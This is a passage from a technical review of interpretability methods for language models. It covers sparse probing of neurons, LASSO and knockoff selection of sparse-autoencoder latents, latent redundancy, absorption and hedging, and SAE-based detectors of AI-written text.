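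The effect of model size varied by feature. Probes needed fewer neurons in larger models to detect programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and for some simple properties of the text it was lowest in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models gain dedicated neurons for rarer features but also split broad features into narrower ones. A large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online, so a probe for "all capitals" would need more neurons even though each is more specialised. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had earlier applied elastic-net probes to smaller models and found similar differences between labels, with many neurons involved for verbs and only a few for interjections.

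Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. They recommend removing the selected neurons and probing again until nothing useful is left. The number of rounds would roughly indicate how many alternative subsets exist, which a single sparse probe can't show.

### A good probe with a bad ranking

Many studies rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with the top k neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. The study used the 768 neurons in each of three layers of M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, with labels for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute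 and layer.

They compared three ways to rank neurons:

- by the size of their weights in a linear probe;
- by adding one neuron at a time to a probe that assumes activations follow a Gaussian distribution;
- by the gap between class averages, with no probe at all.

They then tested both probes with each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking. In almost half of the 156 cases, every proper ranking did better than the random one, and every reversed ranking did worse. In the rest, one probe using neurons from a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other probe using the top neurons from its own ranking.

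The Gaussian probe caused both kinds of anomaly, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ranking. It often did well because it memorised which words have which label, as Antverg and Belinkov showed by assigning random labels to words and checking how well each probe learned them. In other cases it did badly because few of the informative neurons had Gaussian activations.

The solution is to compare rankings using the same probe. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking when it had few neurons and with its own ranking when it had many. The proper rankings generally beat random and reversed ones, so they contained information. The ranking by class averages usually trailed the other two in these tests, but it was the best at finding neurons that affect the model's predictions.

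This criticism also applies to Dalvi and colleagues, who ranked BERT's neurons by their weights in one probe and tested the top ones with a similar probe. High accuracy with ten neurons shows that those ten are enough for that kind of probe. To show that the ranking found unusually good neurons, one would also need the accuracy with ten randomly chosen neurons.

### Selected latents against ordinary probes

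If each SAE latent tracks a single concept, latents should suit sparse selection better than neurons do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes/no datasets, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty to those latents.

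The baselines were five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the model's full activations at the same token. Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. They then asked whether adding SAE probes would improve test results for a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. The practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance would fall slightly.

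SAE probes gave no average improvement when data were poor, even though a short list of meaningful latents leaves less room for overfitting. This held with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half of the labels flipped. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Part of the drop in performance may come from the SAE rather than from selection. The latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information, and they usually contain less. But probes with more latents did better on average, which suggests that cutting the list to 16 also hurt performance.

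A subset of latents that is sufficient on one dataset can fail on another. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The English data could not have revealed this failure, and an analyst who had discarded the other latents as unnecessary would have had none left to try.

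The choice of baseline also matters a lot in these comparisons. Earlier work from Anthropic found that SAE probes had a small advantage when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. When the SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. Using the highest activations raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way of combining tokens.

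Short lists of latents did help find problems with datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe could have revealed this too, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on other text.

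Another latent seemed to detect errors in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On sentences that three language models judged mislabelled by majority vote, this latent alone was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which beat logistic regression. Across all the sentences, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy. The gap on the mislabelled sentences is only weak evidence that small subsets resist bad labels, because any classifier that disagrees with the original labels gains accuracy on those sentences.

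### Latents as hypotheses about text

Peng and colleagues argue that such tests use SAEs for the wrong task. In all of them, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it. They say an ordinary probe suits that task, and SAEs are more useful when the researcher wants to know which concepts predict an outcome. Peng and Movva, the position paper's lead authors, also developed the main method it cites as a success, so they aren't neutral, but their distinction is reasonable.

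Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduce that method under the name HypotheSAEs. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent by comparing texts on which it fires with texts on which it doesn't.

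One resulting hypothesis is that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 at least 0.06 higher than the baselines' on synthetic datasets where the correct hypotheses are known.

The second step can use LASSO or any other statistical model, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes. That paper selects latents while accounting for other variables the researcher chooses. For example, if newspapers with more readers also print more headlines about celebrities, a researcher could include the newspaper as a variable so that the model doesn't attribute the effect of a larger readership to a celebrity latent.

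Selecting one of several near-copies does much less harm when generating hypotheses than when explaining a network. If two latents both fire on expressions of surprise, either one leads to roughly the same hypothesis, which the researcher can then test on new headlines without the SAE. But even if insults and complaints affect the outcome separately, LASSO can still select a latent that responds to both, which would lead to the hypothesis that hostility matters.

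### Detecting AI-written text

People accused of submitting AI-written work should be able to see why a detector flagged it, but the strongest detectors are networks whose outputs come with no explanation. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier from selected latents that have accurate descriptions.

Dugan and colleagues took latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and recorded each one's highest activation in each document. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on 50 documents. They kept latents whose predicted and actual strengths had a rank correlation above 0.7, and fitted a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty. The correlation filter ignores the label and removes latents that are hard to describe, whether or not they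 are redundant.

They compared several versions, training on about 610,000 documents by people and 41 language models. These are the AUCs, in percent, on held-out documents like the training data and on three test sets that differ from it:

| Classifier | Similar texts | Shifted set 1 | Shifted set 2 | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words, punctuation and grammar | 81.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
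| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Latents of the original model, no filter | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Latents of the original model, well described only | 95.2 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Same, with the SAEs further trained on these texts | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned detector, well described only | 99.2 | 91.1 | 82.4 | 92.0 |

The classifiers built on the original model's latents are worse than the fine-tuned detector on familiar texts but mostly better on the shifted sets. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often generalise worse than ordinary probes on the same activations. The results here don't necessarily contradict that finding, because the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the original model. The advantage on the shifted sets could therefore come entirely from not fine-tuning the model,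 with the SAE adding nothing to accuracy.

On the second shifted set, the filter lowers the AUC from 94.2 to 88.2 for the original SAEs but only from 95.9 to 95.3 for the further-trained ones. So some useful latents in the original SAEs were hard to describe, and an analyst who reads only well-described latents would miss them.

To test the explanations, Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, and compared the change in the classifier's output with the importance the classifier had assigned to that feature. The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for academic peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the general texts. One likely reason is that rewriting a text to remove one feature also changes others. In one version tested on the general texts, untargeted latents shifted by more than half as much as the targeted one.

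Another experiment tested whether AI-written texts could be disguised as human. Asking a model simply to make a text sound more human changed the classifier's verdict for at most 8.7% of documents. Giving the model the list of active features, over three rounds, changed it for 60% to 100%. This is good evidence that the lists explain the classifier, which by design can only use these features, but it isn't evidence about how Gemma itself processes text.

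The lists also show how much these classifiers can depend on formatting. One latent fires on double colons after bold headings, which occur in 11 of the human peer reviews and 54,293 of those written by GPT-4o. Every trained classifier was almost perfect on the peer reviews, even the one that uses only counts of words, punctuation and grammar. Dugan and colleagues argue that a consistent formatting habit may be a legitimate sign of AI writing, and that whoever runs the detector should decide case by case.

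### How much the lists change

If different methods selected very different units for the same label, it would be hard to treat any one list as a finding about the network. Some evidence on this comes from Antverg and Belinkov, who compared the top 100 of 768 neurons from each of their three rankings. Three random sets of that size would share about 1.7 neurons on average, and the actual overlap was larger in all 156 cases.

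Ranking neurons by class averages produced top-100 lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French that shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. This is one of the stronger examples, and the Gaussian ranking rarely gave consistent results across languages. So many methods agree on some neurons, but much of a given list may depend on the method.

SAEs add another source of variation, because retraining one with a different random seed can produce different latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a very small SAE, with only 15 latents, five times. For every two runs, it paired up their latents and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the pairs matched. The paper contrasts this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for large SAEs using the same procedure.

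The rate also depends on how many latents may fire at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when the limit was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single training run also predicted fairly well which latents would be stable (AUC 0.87). An analyst could use such statistics to flag LASSO-selected latents that may be unstable, without training more SAEs.

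A low match rate may be only a minor problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while each unstable latent has little effect. They also found that the unstable latents reflect the same low-dimensional subspaces in different runs, but each SAE divides these subspaces differently. Two analysts with different SAEs could therefore select different latents for the same label and both identify the correct subspace, although they would be wrong to treat the individual latents as the network's own units.

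These studies measure how the available latents change, but direct measurements of how a selected list changes with the sample or the penalty are harder to find. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* ranks latents by their median position across fits, which partly accounts for instability but doesn't measure it.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs address the narrower question of how many selected latents are likely to be false discoveries. Enkhbayar used them to select 129 latents from Pythia-70M that predict the sentiment of film-review sentences. A false discovery here is a null latent, meaning one that is dispensable given all the other candidates.

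The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the candidates, here the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents.
2. Generate a knockoff of each latent without looking at the labels. Swapping any latent with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty to the latents and knockoffs together.
4. Score each latent by $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff.
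5. Select the latents with $W_j \ge \tau$, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here # means "the number of", and q is the target rate of false discoveries, which Enkhbayar set to 0.1.

The threshold relies on a null latent being no better than its knockoff, which makes its score equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with very negative scores therefore estimates how many null latents have equally large positive scores. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents scored above it. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, since adding one to the count gives 12/129, or about 9.3%, while 13/129 would exceed the 10% limit.

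This control applies to the average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 latents are false discoveries, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report it that way. He also interprets strongly negative scores as a sign that a latent is misleading. But some null latents are expected to look less important than their knockoffs by chance, and the method uses them to set the threshold.

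As further evidence, the paper reports that the selected latents have average scores 5.4 times the average absolute score of the others. This is largely circular, because the scores determined the selection.

**The Gaussian approximation.** Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs as if the latents followed a joint Gaussian distribution. If X holds the centred activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the knockoffs are

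$$\tilde X = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UL^\top, \qquad LL^\top = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S, \qquad S = sI$$

where U is random Gaussian noise and s is a single number. Each knockoff then has the same covariance with every other latent as the original does. But one of the top ten latents fires on only 5% of the sentences and is exactly zero on the rest, while a Gaussian knockoff almost never repeats a value exactly. Swapping the two would clearly change the distribution, so the conditions for the guarantee don't hold exactly. The paper's list of contributions nonetheless claims that its control requires no assumption of normality.

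This can produce false discoveries. Suppose latent b measures how strongly a review expresses praise, and latent a equals 1 when b fires and 0 otherwise. Positive labels become more likely as b increases, but the effect levels off. Because a is determined by b, it adds no information and is therefore null. A logistic regression that is linear in b can still use a to fit the curve. The Gaussian knockoff copies a's correlation with b but not their exact relationship, so a can easily score higher than its knockoff.

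Choosing the 512 most active latents doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. However, it excludes more than 98% of the SAE's latents, including any that fire on only a few strongly emotional words. It also means that whether a latent counts as null depends on the other 511 candidates, so a latent could pass because it correlates with a more informative one that was excluded. Seven of the ten highest-scoring latents fire on more than half of the sentences, so they probably don't track a narrow concept.

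The paper reports 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences. According to the figure caption, this is the accuracy of the selected latents alone, but according to the text, it is the accuracy of the regression on all the latents and knockoffs. Either way, the paper uses the same sentences for fitting and testing, and it doesn't compare the result with a probe on all the latents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the 129 latents are a sufficient subset.

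Suppose two latents are exact copies and both predict sentiment well. Neither adds anything once the other is known, so both are null, and an ideal knockoff procedure should treat selecting either one as a false discovery, even though the signal they share is real. LASSO would still select one of them. Stability selection has a milder version of this problem because near-copies split the selections between them.

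Near-copies weaken the test, even though they aren't strictly null. A latent is easiest to tell from its knockoff when s is large, because their covariance is the latent's variance minus s. To keep the formula valid, Enkhbayar sets s to the smaller of 0.95 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If all latents have variance 1 and just two of them have a correlation of 0.98, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.02, so s is at most 0.04. Every latent, including those unrelated to the pair, then has a correlation of at least 0.96 with its own knockoff.

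Enkhbayar also adds 0.002 to the diagonal of Σ for numerical stability. If two latents are exact copies, this gives an s of 0.004 and a correlation of about 0.996 between each latent and its knockoff. The regression can then hardly distinguish latents from knockoffs, so real predictors may fail the test. The paper doesn't report s, so it is unclear how many of the 383 rejected latents failed for this reason.

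Merging near-copies before generating the knockoffs, without using the labels, therefore allows a larger s and gives the test more power for every remaining latent. Enkhbayar suggests a similar approach for future work, testing groups of latents first and then testing within the groups that pass. An analyst who tests only one representative of each group of near-copies would still need to check that the differences between the group's members contain nothing important.

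Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would only test for association between latents and labels. The labels describe the film reviews, and Pythia-70M might never use the selected latents when it predicts the next word. Enkhbayar concedes that association doesn't imply causal importance, but describes the method in the abstract as a way to find "real computational patterns".

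## Duplicate and overlapping latents in sparse autoencoders

Near-duplicate features cause problems for LASSO, stability selection and knockoffs, so an analyst using an SAE needs to know how many of its latents are near-duplicates. Large SAEs contain many latents with related meanings, but only some of these are near-duplicates. Dropping one of the others can remove information that no remaining latent carries.

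### How latents come to be related

An SAE is trained to produce accurate reconstructions and sparse activations. The standard loss doesn't measure whether the latents differ from one another or match the network's own features, so they can overlap in several ways.

Duplicate latents fire on the same inputs and write the same direction. Suppose a single latent for Arabic text would fire at strength 4. Two copies that each fire at strength 2 give the same reconstruction and the same penalty on the sum of activations, so the usual training loss doesn't favor removing one. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, does discourage duplicates, because a copy takes up one of the k places. An analyst can safely drop one of the two copies, but must then double the strength of the other, or the feature will seem half as strong as it is.

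Splitting divides a general feature into narrower ones. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the SAE to train dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents on the activations of CLIP, an image model. A latent for golden retrievers in the smaller dictionary corresponded to six in the larger one, which responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Each of the six had a decoder cosine of 0.65 to 0.75 with the general latent but only about 0.5 with the other five, as expected if each direction is the general one plus an unrelated remainder (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Keeping only one of the six would preserve what they share but lose the other five remainders. Splitting also depends on the training method, since two standard types of SAE had nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes.

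In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track US cities but doesn't fire on "New York" or "Detroit", which have their own latents. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents "Detroit" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for US cities and one for Detroit. Two separate latents would each fire at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent for the combined direction would reconstruct the activation equally well at a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Someone who labels the general latent "US cities" would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent Detroit as a US city.

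Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature separately, so it blends correlated features into one latent. Suppose a single latent must represent both "city" and "capital", and one city in five is a capital. If the latent outputs only the city direction, the average squared error per city is 0.20. Mixing in about a quarter as much of the capital direction lowers this to 0.15. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with these proportions, it learned roughly this mixture. The latent's output is slightly wrong for every city, and no latent represents capitals.

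Finally, the two base64 latents discussed earlier are an example of sharding. They write similar directions but fire on different characters. Because only one fires at a time, the reconstruction and the penalty are about the same as for a single base64 latent.

These patterns look quite different to an analyst who compares pairs of latents:

| Pattern | Do the latents fire together? | Cosine of their decoder directions |
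|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Nearly always | Near 1 |
| Splitting | Sometimes | About 0.5 among the retriever latents |
| Absorption | Rarely, if absorption is complete | 0.71 in the Detroit example |
| Sharding | Rarely | High |

Hedging is missing from the table because it affects a single latent. Correlation grouping with a strict cut-off finds the duplicates and little else.

### Redundant pairs in more than 600 SAEs

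*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) measures how common such pairs are in more than 600 SAEs, mostly for language models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also rank latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input.

In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant links as the average active latent (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. Redundancy is therefore concentrated among the latents that analysts are most likely to examine. For example, Enkhbayar's knockoff test started from the 512 most active latents, and near-copies among them would have weakened the test.

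A high decoder cosine doesn't reveal which pattern a pair follows, so Zhang and Wang also checked where the latents fire. They compared the aligned pairs with pairs whose decoder cosine was below 0.3 and whose latents fired about equally often:

| Where the two latents fire | Cosine of 0.7 or more | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate positions | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| One largely inside the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
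| Nearly the same positions | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Less than a third of the aligned pairs look like duplicates. Merging every pair above 0.7 would mostly combine latents that fire on noticeably different inputs.

Not all of the 21.5% should be counted as sharding. Most latents fire rarely, so two unrelated ones seldom fire together, as the 80.0% for dissimilar pairs shows. Complete absorption also produces latents that write similar directions at separate positions, as in the Detroit example. Zhang and Wang associate absorption with nested positions, but that holds only when the general latent still fires on most of the specific inputs.

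Stricter tests show much less sharding. When the two latents must also have clearly different encoder directions, only 2.6% to 3.8% of redundant pairs qualify, depending on how many latents fire per input. In another test, a language model read the contexts in which each latent of a pair fires, without being told which pairs were aligned. It consistently described 15.8% of the pairs that were aligned but fired separately as two subclasses of one category, compared with 3.3% of dissimilar pairs. One of the aligned pairs it described this way had a latent for "they" and another for "he" and "she". About half of the pairs had too little evidence for the model to judge, so the true share could be higher.

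### The determiner pair

Zhang and Wang examined one pair of latents in an SAE with 65,536 latents for the eighth layer of Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.21. On 192 passages from Wikipedia, the latent for "the" fired 316 times and the possessive latent 57 times, and they fired together 7 times.

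They then tested whether the two directions have similar effects. They wrote 20 prompts that could continue with the word "aim", such as "The committee's primary" and "His ultimate", and kept the 18 where neither latent was active on the last token. At that token, they added a vector along one latent's decoder direction, scaled to 5% of the typical length of an activation vector, and ran the rest of the network. They repeated this with the other latent.

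The score for "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with the direction of the "the" latent and 0.61 with that of the possessive latent. It rose on 15 of the 18 prompts with the first direction and on 16 with the second. The two sets of changes across the prompts had a cosine of 0.94. Two control latents with dissimilar directions raised the score by 0.47 less on average. This makes sense, since a noun often follows either kind of determiner.

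The cosine of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only one word, which Zhang and Wang chose after some exploration, not the network's whole output. As with activation similarity, two lists of mostly positive numbers also have a fairly high cosine even if they have little else in common. The experiment supports the claim that both latents push the network towards "aim", but it doesn't establish that they are interchangeable.

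Grouping latents by correlation would miss this pair. The two latents fire together only 7 times, so the correlation between their on-off patterns is at most 0.05 (7/√(316 × 57)), far below even the loose cut-off in the self-driving study. A sparse regression could also drop one of the two latents. If a label were true wherever either latent fires, its correlation would be about 0.93 with the latent for "the" and 0.39 with the possessive one, so LASSO with a penalty between 0.4 and 0.9 would keep only the latent for "the".

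Grouping latents by decoder cosine similarity would find the pair, but keeping only one latent would lose either the possessives or most of the determiners. Adding the two activations is better because the sum approximates how much the SAE writes along the shared direction. The separate activations are also worth keeping if the difference between "the" and "whose" might matter.

### Tests with known features

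Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used such data in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* to study what happens when an SAE has too many or too few latents. They measured how well an SAE recovered the true features by pairing latents with features one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the paired directions. They measured consistency the same way, by pairing the latents of two SAEs trained with different random seeds.

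With 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but consistency was only 0.77. The two scores differ because recovery counts only the 80 best matches, while consistency counts all 160 latents. Several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, so each run can learn different extra latents. Low consistency therefore doesn't show that the SAE missed the features. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores were low, at 0.75 and 0.60.

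One SAE can have too many latents for some features and too few for others. When Song and colleagues made some groups of features more common than others, the number of latents for each group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another got about 25 times as many latents. This could explain why Zhang and Wang find more redundancy among dominant latents. But the extra latents don't seem to make common latents unstable across seeds. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different seeds rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

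Chanin and colleagues tested when hedging occurs by training a sparse autoencoder with a single latent on two artificial features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When they tended not to occur together, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the other feature, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't help. A stronger penalty did help in one case, when the features were positively correlated but each could occur without the other.

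They then looked for hedging in SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. If old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents, which can now represent the missing features. The shift was largest in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, but was still greater than chance at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

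Changing an SAE's size can't solve both problems, because hedging gets worse in smaller SAEs and absorption gets worse in larger ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group reconstructs the activations on its own, reduce absorption. But Chanin and colleagues found that they increase hedging, because the innermost group is in effect a very small SAE.

The number of latents that may fire at once has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with 11 active latents per input learned the features exactly. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. With 5, every latent mixed correlated features.

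An analyst who compared SAEs by reconstruction error would miss this problem and choose the wrong SAE. The SAE with 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favours the wrong directions when the limit is too low.

Latents that mix in the same feature become slightly more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose choosing the limit on active latents by the average absolute cosine between decoder directions. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true value of 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it began to rise sharply below about 200 active latents, and sparse probes also worked best around that number. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. They acknowledge that the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling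 out very low limits than at finding the best one. A higher limit may make latents less stable across seeds, as in the study of neighbour crowding.

Removing redundant pairs doesn't fix this kind of mixing. Two latents that each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine of only 0.08, so a threshold of 0.7 would not flag them. Deleting one would also leave the other just as mixed.

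### LASSO in place of the encoder

In the previous sections, LASSO selected units that predict a label across many inputs. Researchers also use it to find the few dictionary directions that make up a single activation vector $h$, a method with the older name of sparse coding:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert h - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j a_j$$

In this regression, the columns are the decoder directions, the rows are the coordinates of $h$, and the coefficient $a_j$ is the strength of latent $j$. Each token needs a separate regression. Two columns are now similar when their latents have similar decoder directions, whether or not the latents fire together. The determiner latents have a cosine of 0.74 here, although their columns have a correlation of at most 0.05 when LASSO predicts a label.

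An SAE's encoder quickly approximates this regression. It calculates every latent's strength in one step, without accounting for how much of $h$ the other latents already explain. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.7 and $h$ lies exactly along one of them. An encoder with the same weights as the decoder gives scores of 1 and 0.7, and the wrong latent fires unless a threshold stops it. LASSO gives the wrong latent a strength of exactly zero, because the right one already accounts for $h$. The usual algorithm, FISTA, repeatedly adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, then lowers each by a fixed amount and sets any negative ones to zero.

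Two papers from 2026 tested whether this works better than an encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested it on artificial data with up to 10,000 features, using combinations of features that never occurred together in training. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size. With a trained SAE's dictionary, it was barely better than the SAE's own encoder. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, because many of its directions are wrong and no method of choosing among them can correct that.

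Choi and colleagues ran a similar test and found a large improvement in some cases. These are their results for a standard SAE when all features are equally common. Dictionary recovery is the average cosine between learned and true directions, and strength recovery is the average correlation between the estimated and true strengths:

| True features | Dictionary recovery | Strength recovery with the encoder | Strength recovery with LASSO |
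|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LASSO helps a lot when the dictionary is good and hardly at all when it is bad, which is compatible with the conclusion of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. An analyst with an existing SAE can't check whether its dictionary is good, because the true directions are unknown.

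Both papers therefore also use LASSO during training, alternating between finding the strengths and updating the dictionary. This worked well for Barin-Pacela and colleagues with up to about 500 features. A classifier on the recovered strengths reached 92% accuracy on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. But recovery fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, recovered nearly everything with up to 12,288 features.

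ConSDL adds a penalty on similar latents and a refitting step, which may account for some of this difference. The refitting step keeps the directions that LASSO selected but estimates their strengths again without LASSO's penalty, which makes them too small. On Pythia-160M, the version with neither addition left 9,767 of 12,288 latents permanently inactive. But the two papers' artificial data also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these additions.

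The artificial data used to test ConSDL are favourable because the features occur independently. Hedging and absorption arise from features that depend on one another, so near-perfect recovery on these data doesn't show that ConSDL avoids either. In fact, LASSO has the same bias that causes absorption. If the dictionary contains directions for US cities, for Detroit and for the two combined, LASSO represents "Detroit" with the combined direction alone, because this gives an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2.

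The gains on real models are small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets using Gemma-2-2B. Their method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. Choi and colleagues found that probes using one or five ConSDL latents did about as well as probes using the same number of ordinary SAE latents.

### Penalties on similar latents

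ConSDL's penalty compares only latents that fire on the same input. For each active latent, it finds the most similar other active latent. If their decoder cosine $s$ is above a chosen margin $\mu$, it adds $(s-\mu)^2$ to the loss, averaged over all such cases. Choi and colleagues tested its effect on dictionaries of 12,288 latents, with refitting in every case. They counted latents as duplicates if their decoder directions were highly similar:

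| Model | Penalty | Duplicates | Latents neither duplicate nor inactive | Consistency of directions | Consistency of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 5,564 | 55% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | Yes | 1 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | No | 3,191 | 74% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | Yes | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The penalty removes nearly all the duplicates, but the consistency score across seeds falls slightly because duplicates had inflated it. Suppose two SAEs have 100 latents each, of which 50 match perfectly and the other 50 have an average cosine of 0.2 with their partners. Their consistency is 0.6. If the other 50 were instead copies of the first 50 in both SAEs, the consistency would be 1, although each SAE would represent only 50 distinct directions. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates before measuring consistency, the score fell for the dictionaries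 without the penalty and stayed high for those with it.

Surplus latents can also lower consistency, as they did in the experiment with 160 latents for 80 features. The effect depends on whether different runs produce the same surplus latents, so a consistency score is hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

In an ordinary SAE, a penalty on latents that fire together would do little about sharding. The determiner latents fired together on only 7 of the 366 tokens where either was active, so the penalty would rarely apply to them. The problem is smaller in ConSDL, because it has no encoder that could make latents with the same direction fire in different contexts. Two latents with identical directions get identical strengths if FISTA starts both at zero, so they fire together and the penalty applies. Latents whose directions differ as much as the determiner pair's could still fire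 separately.

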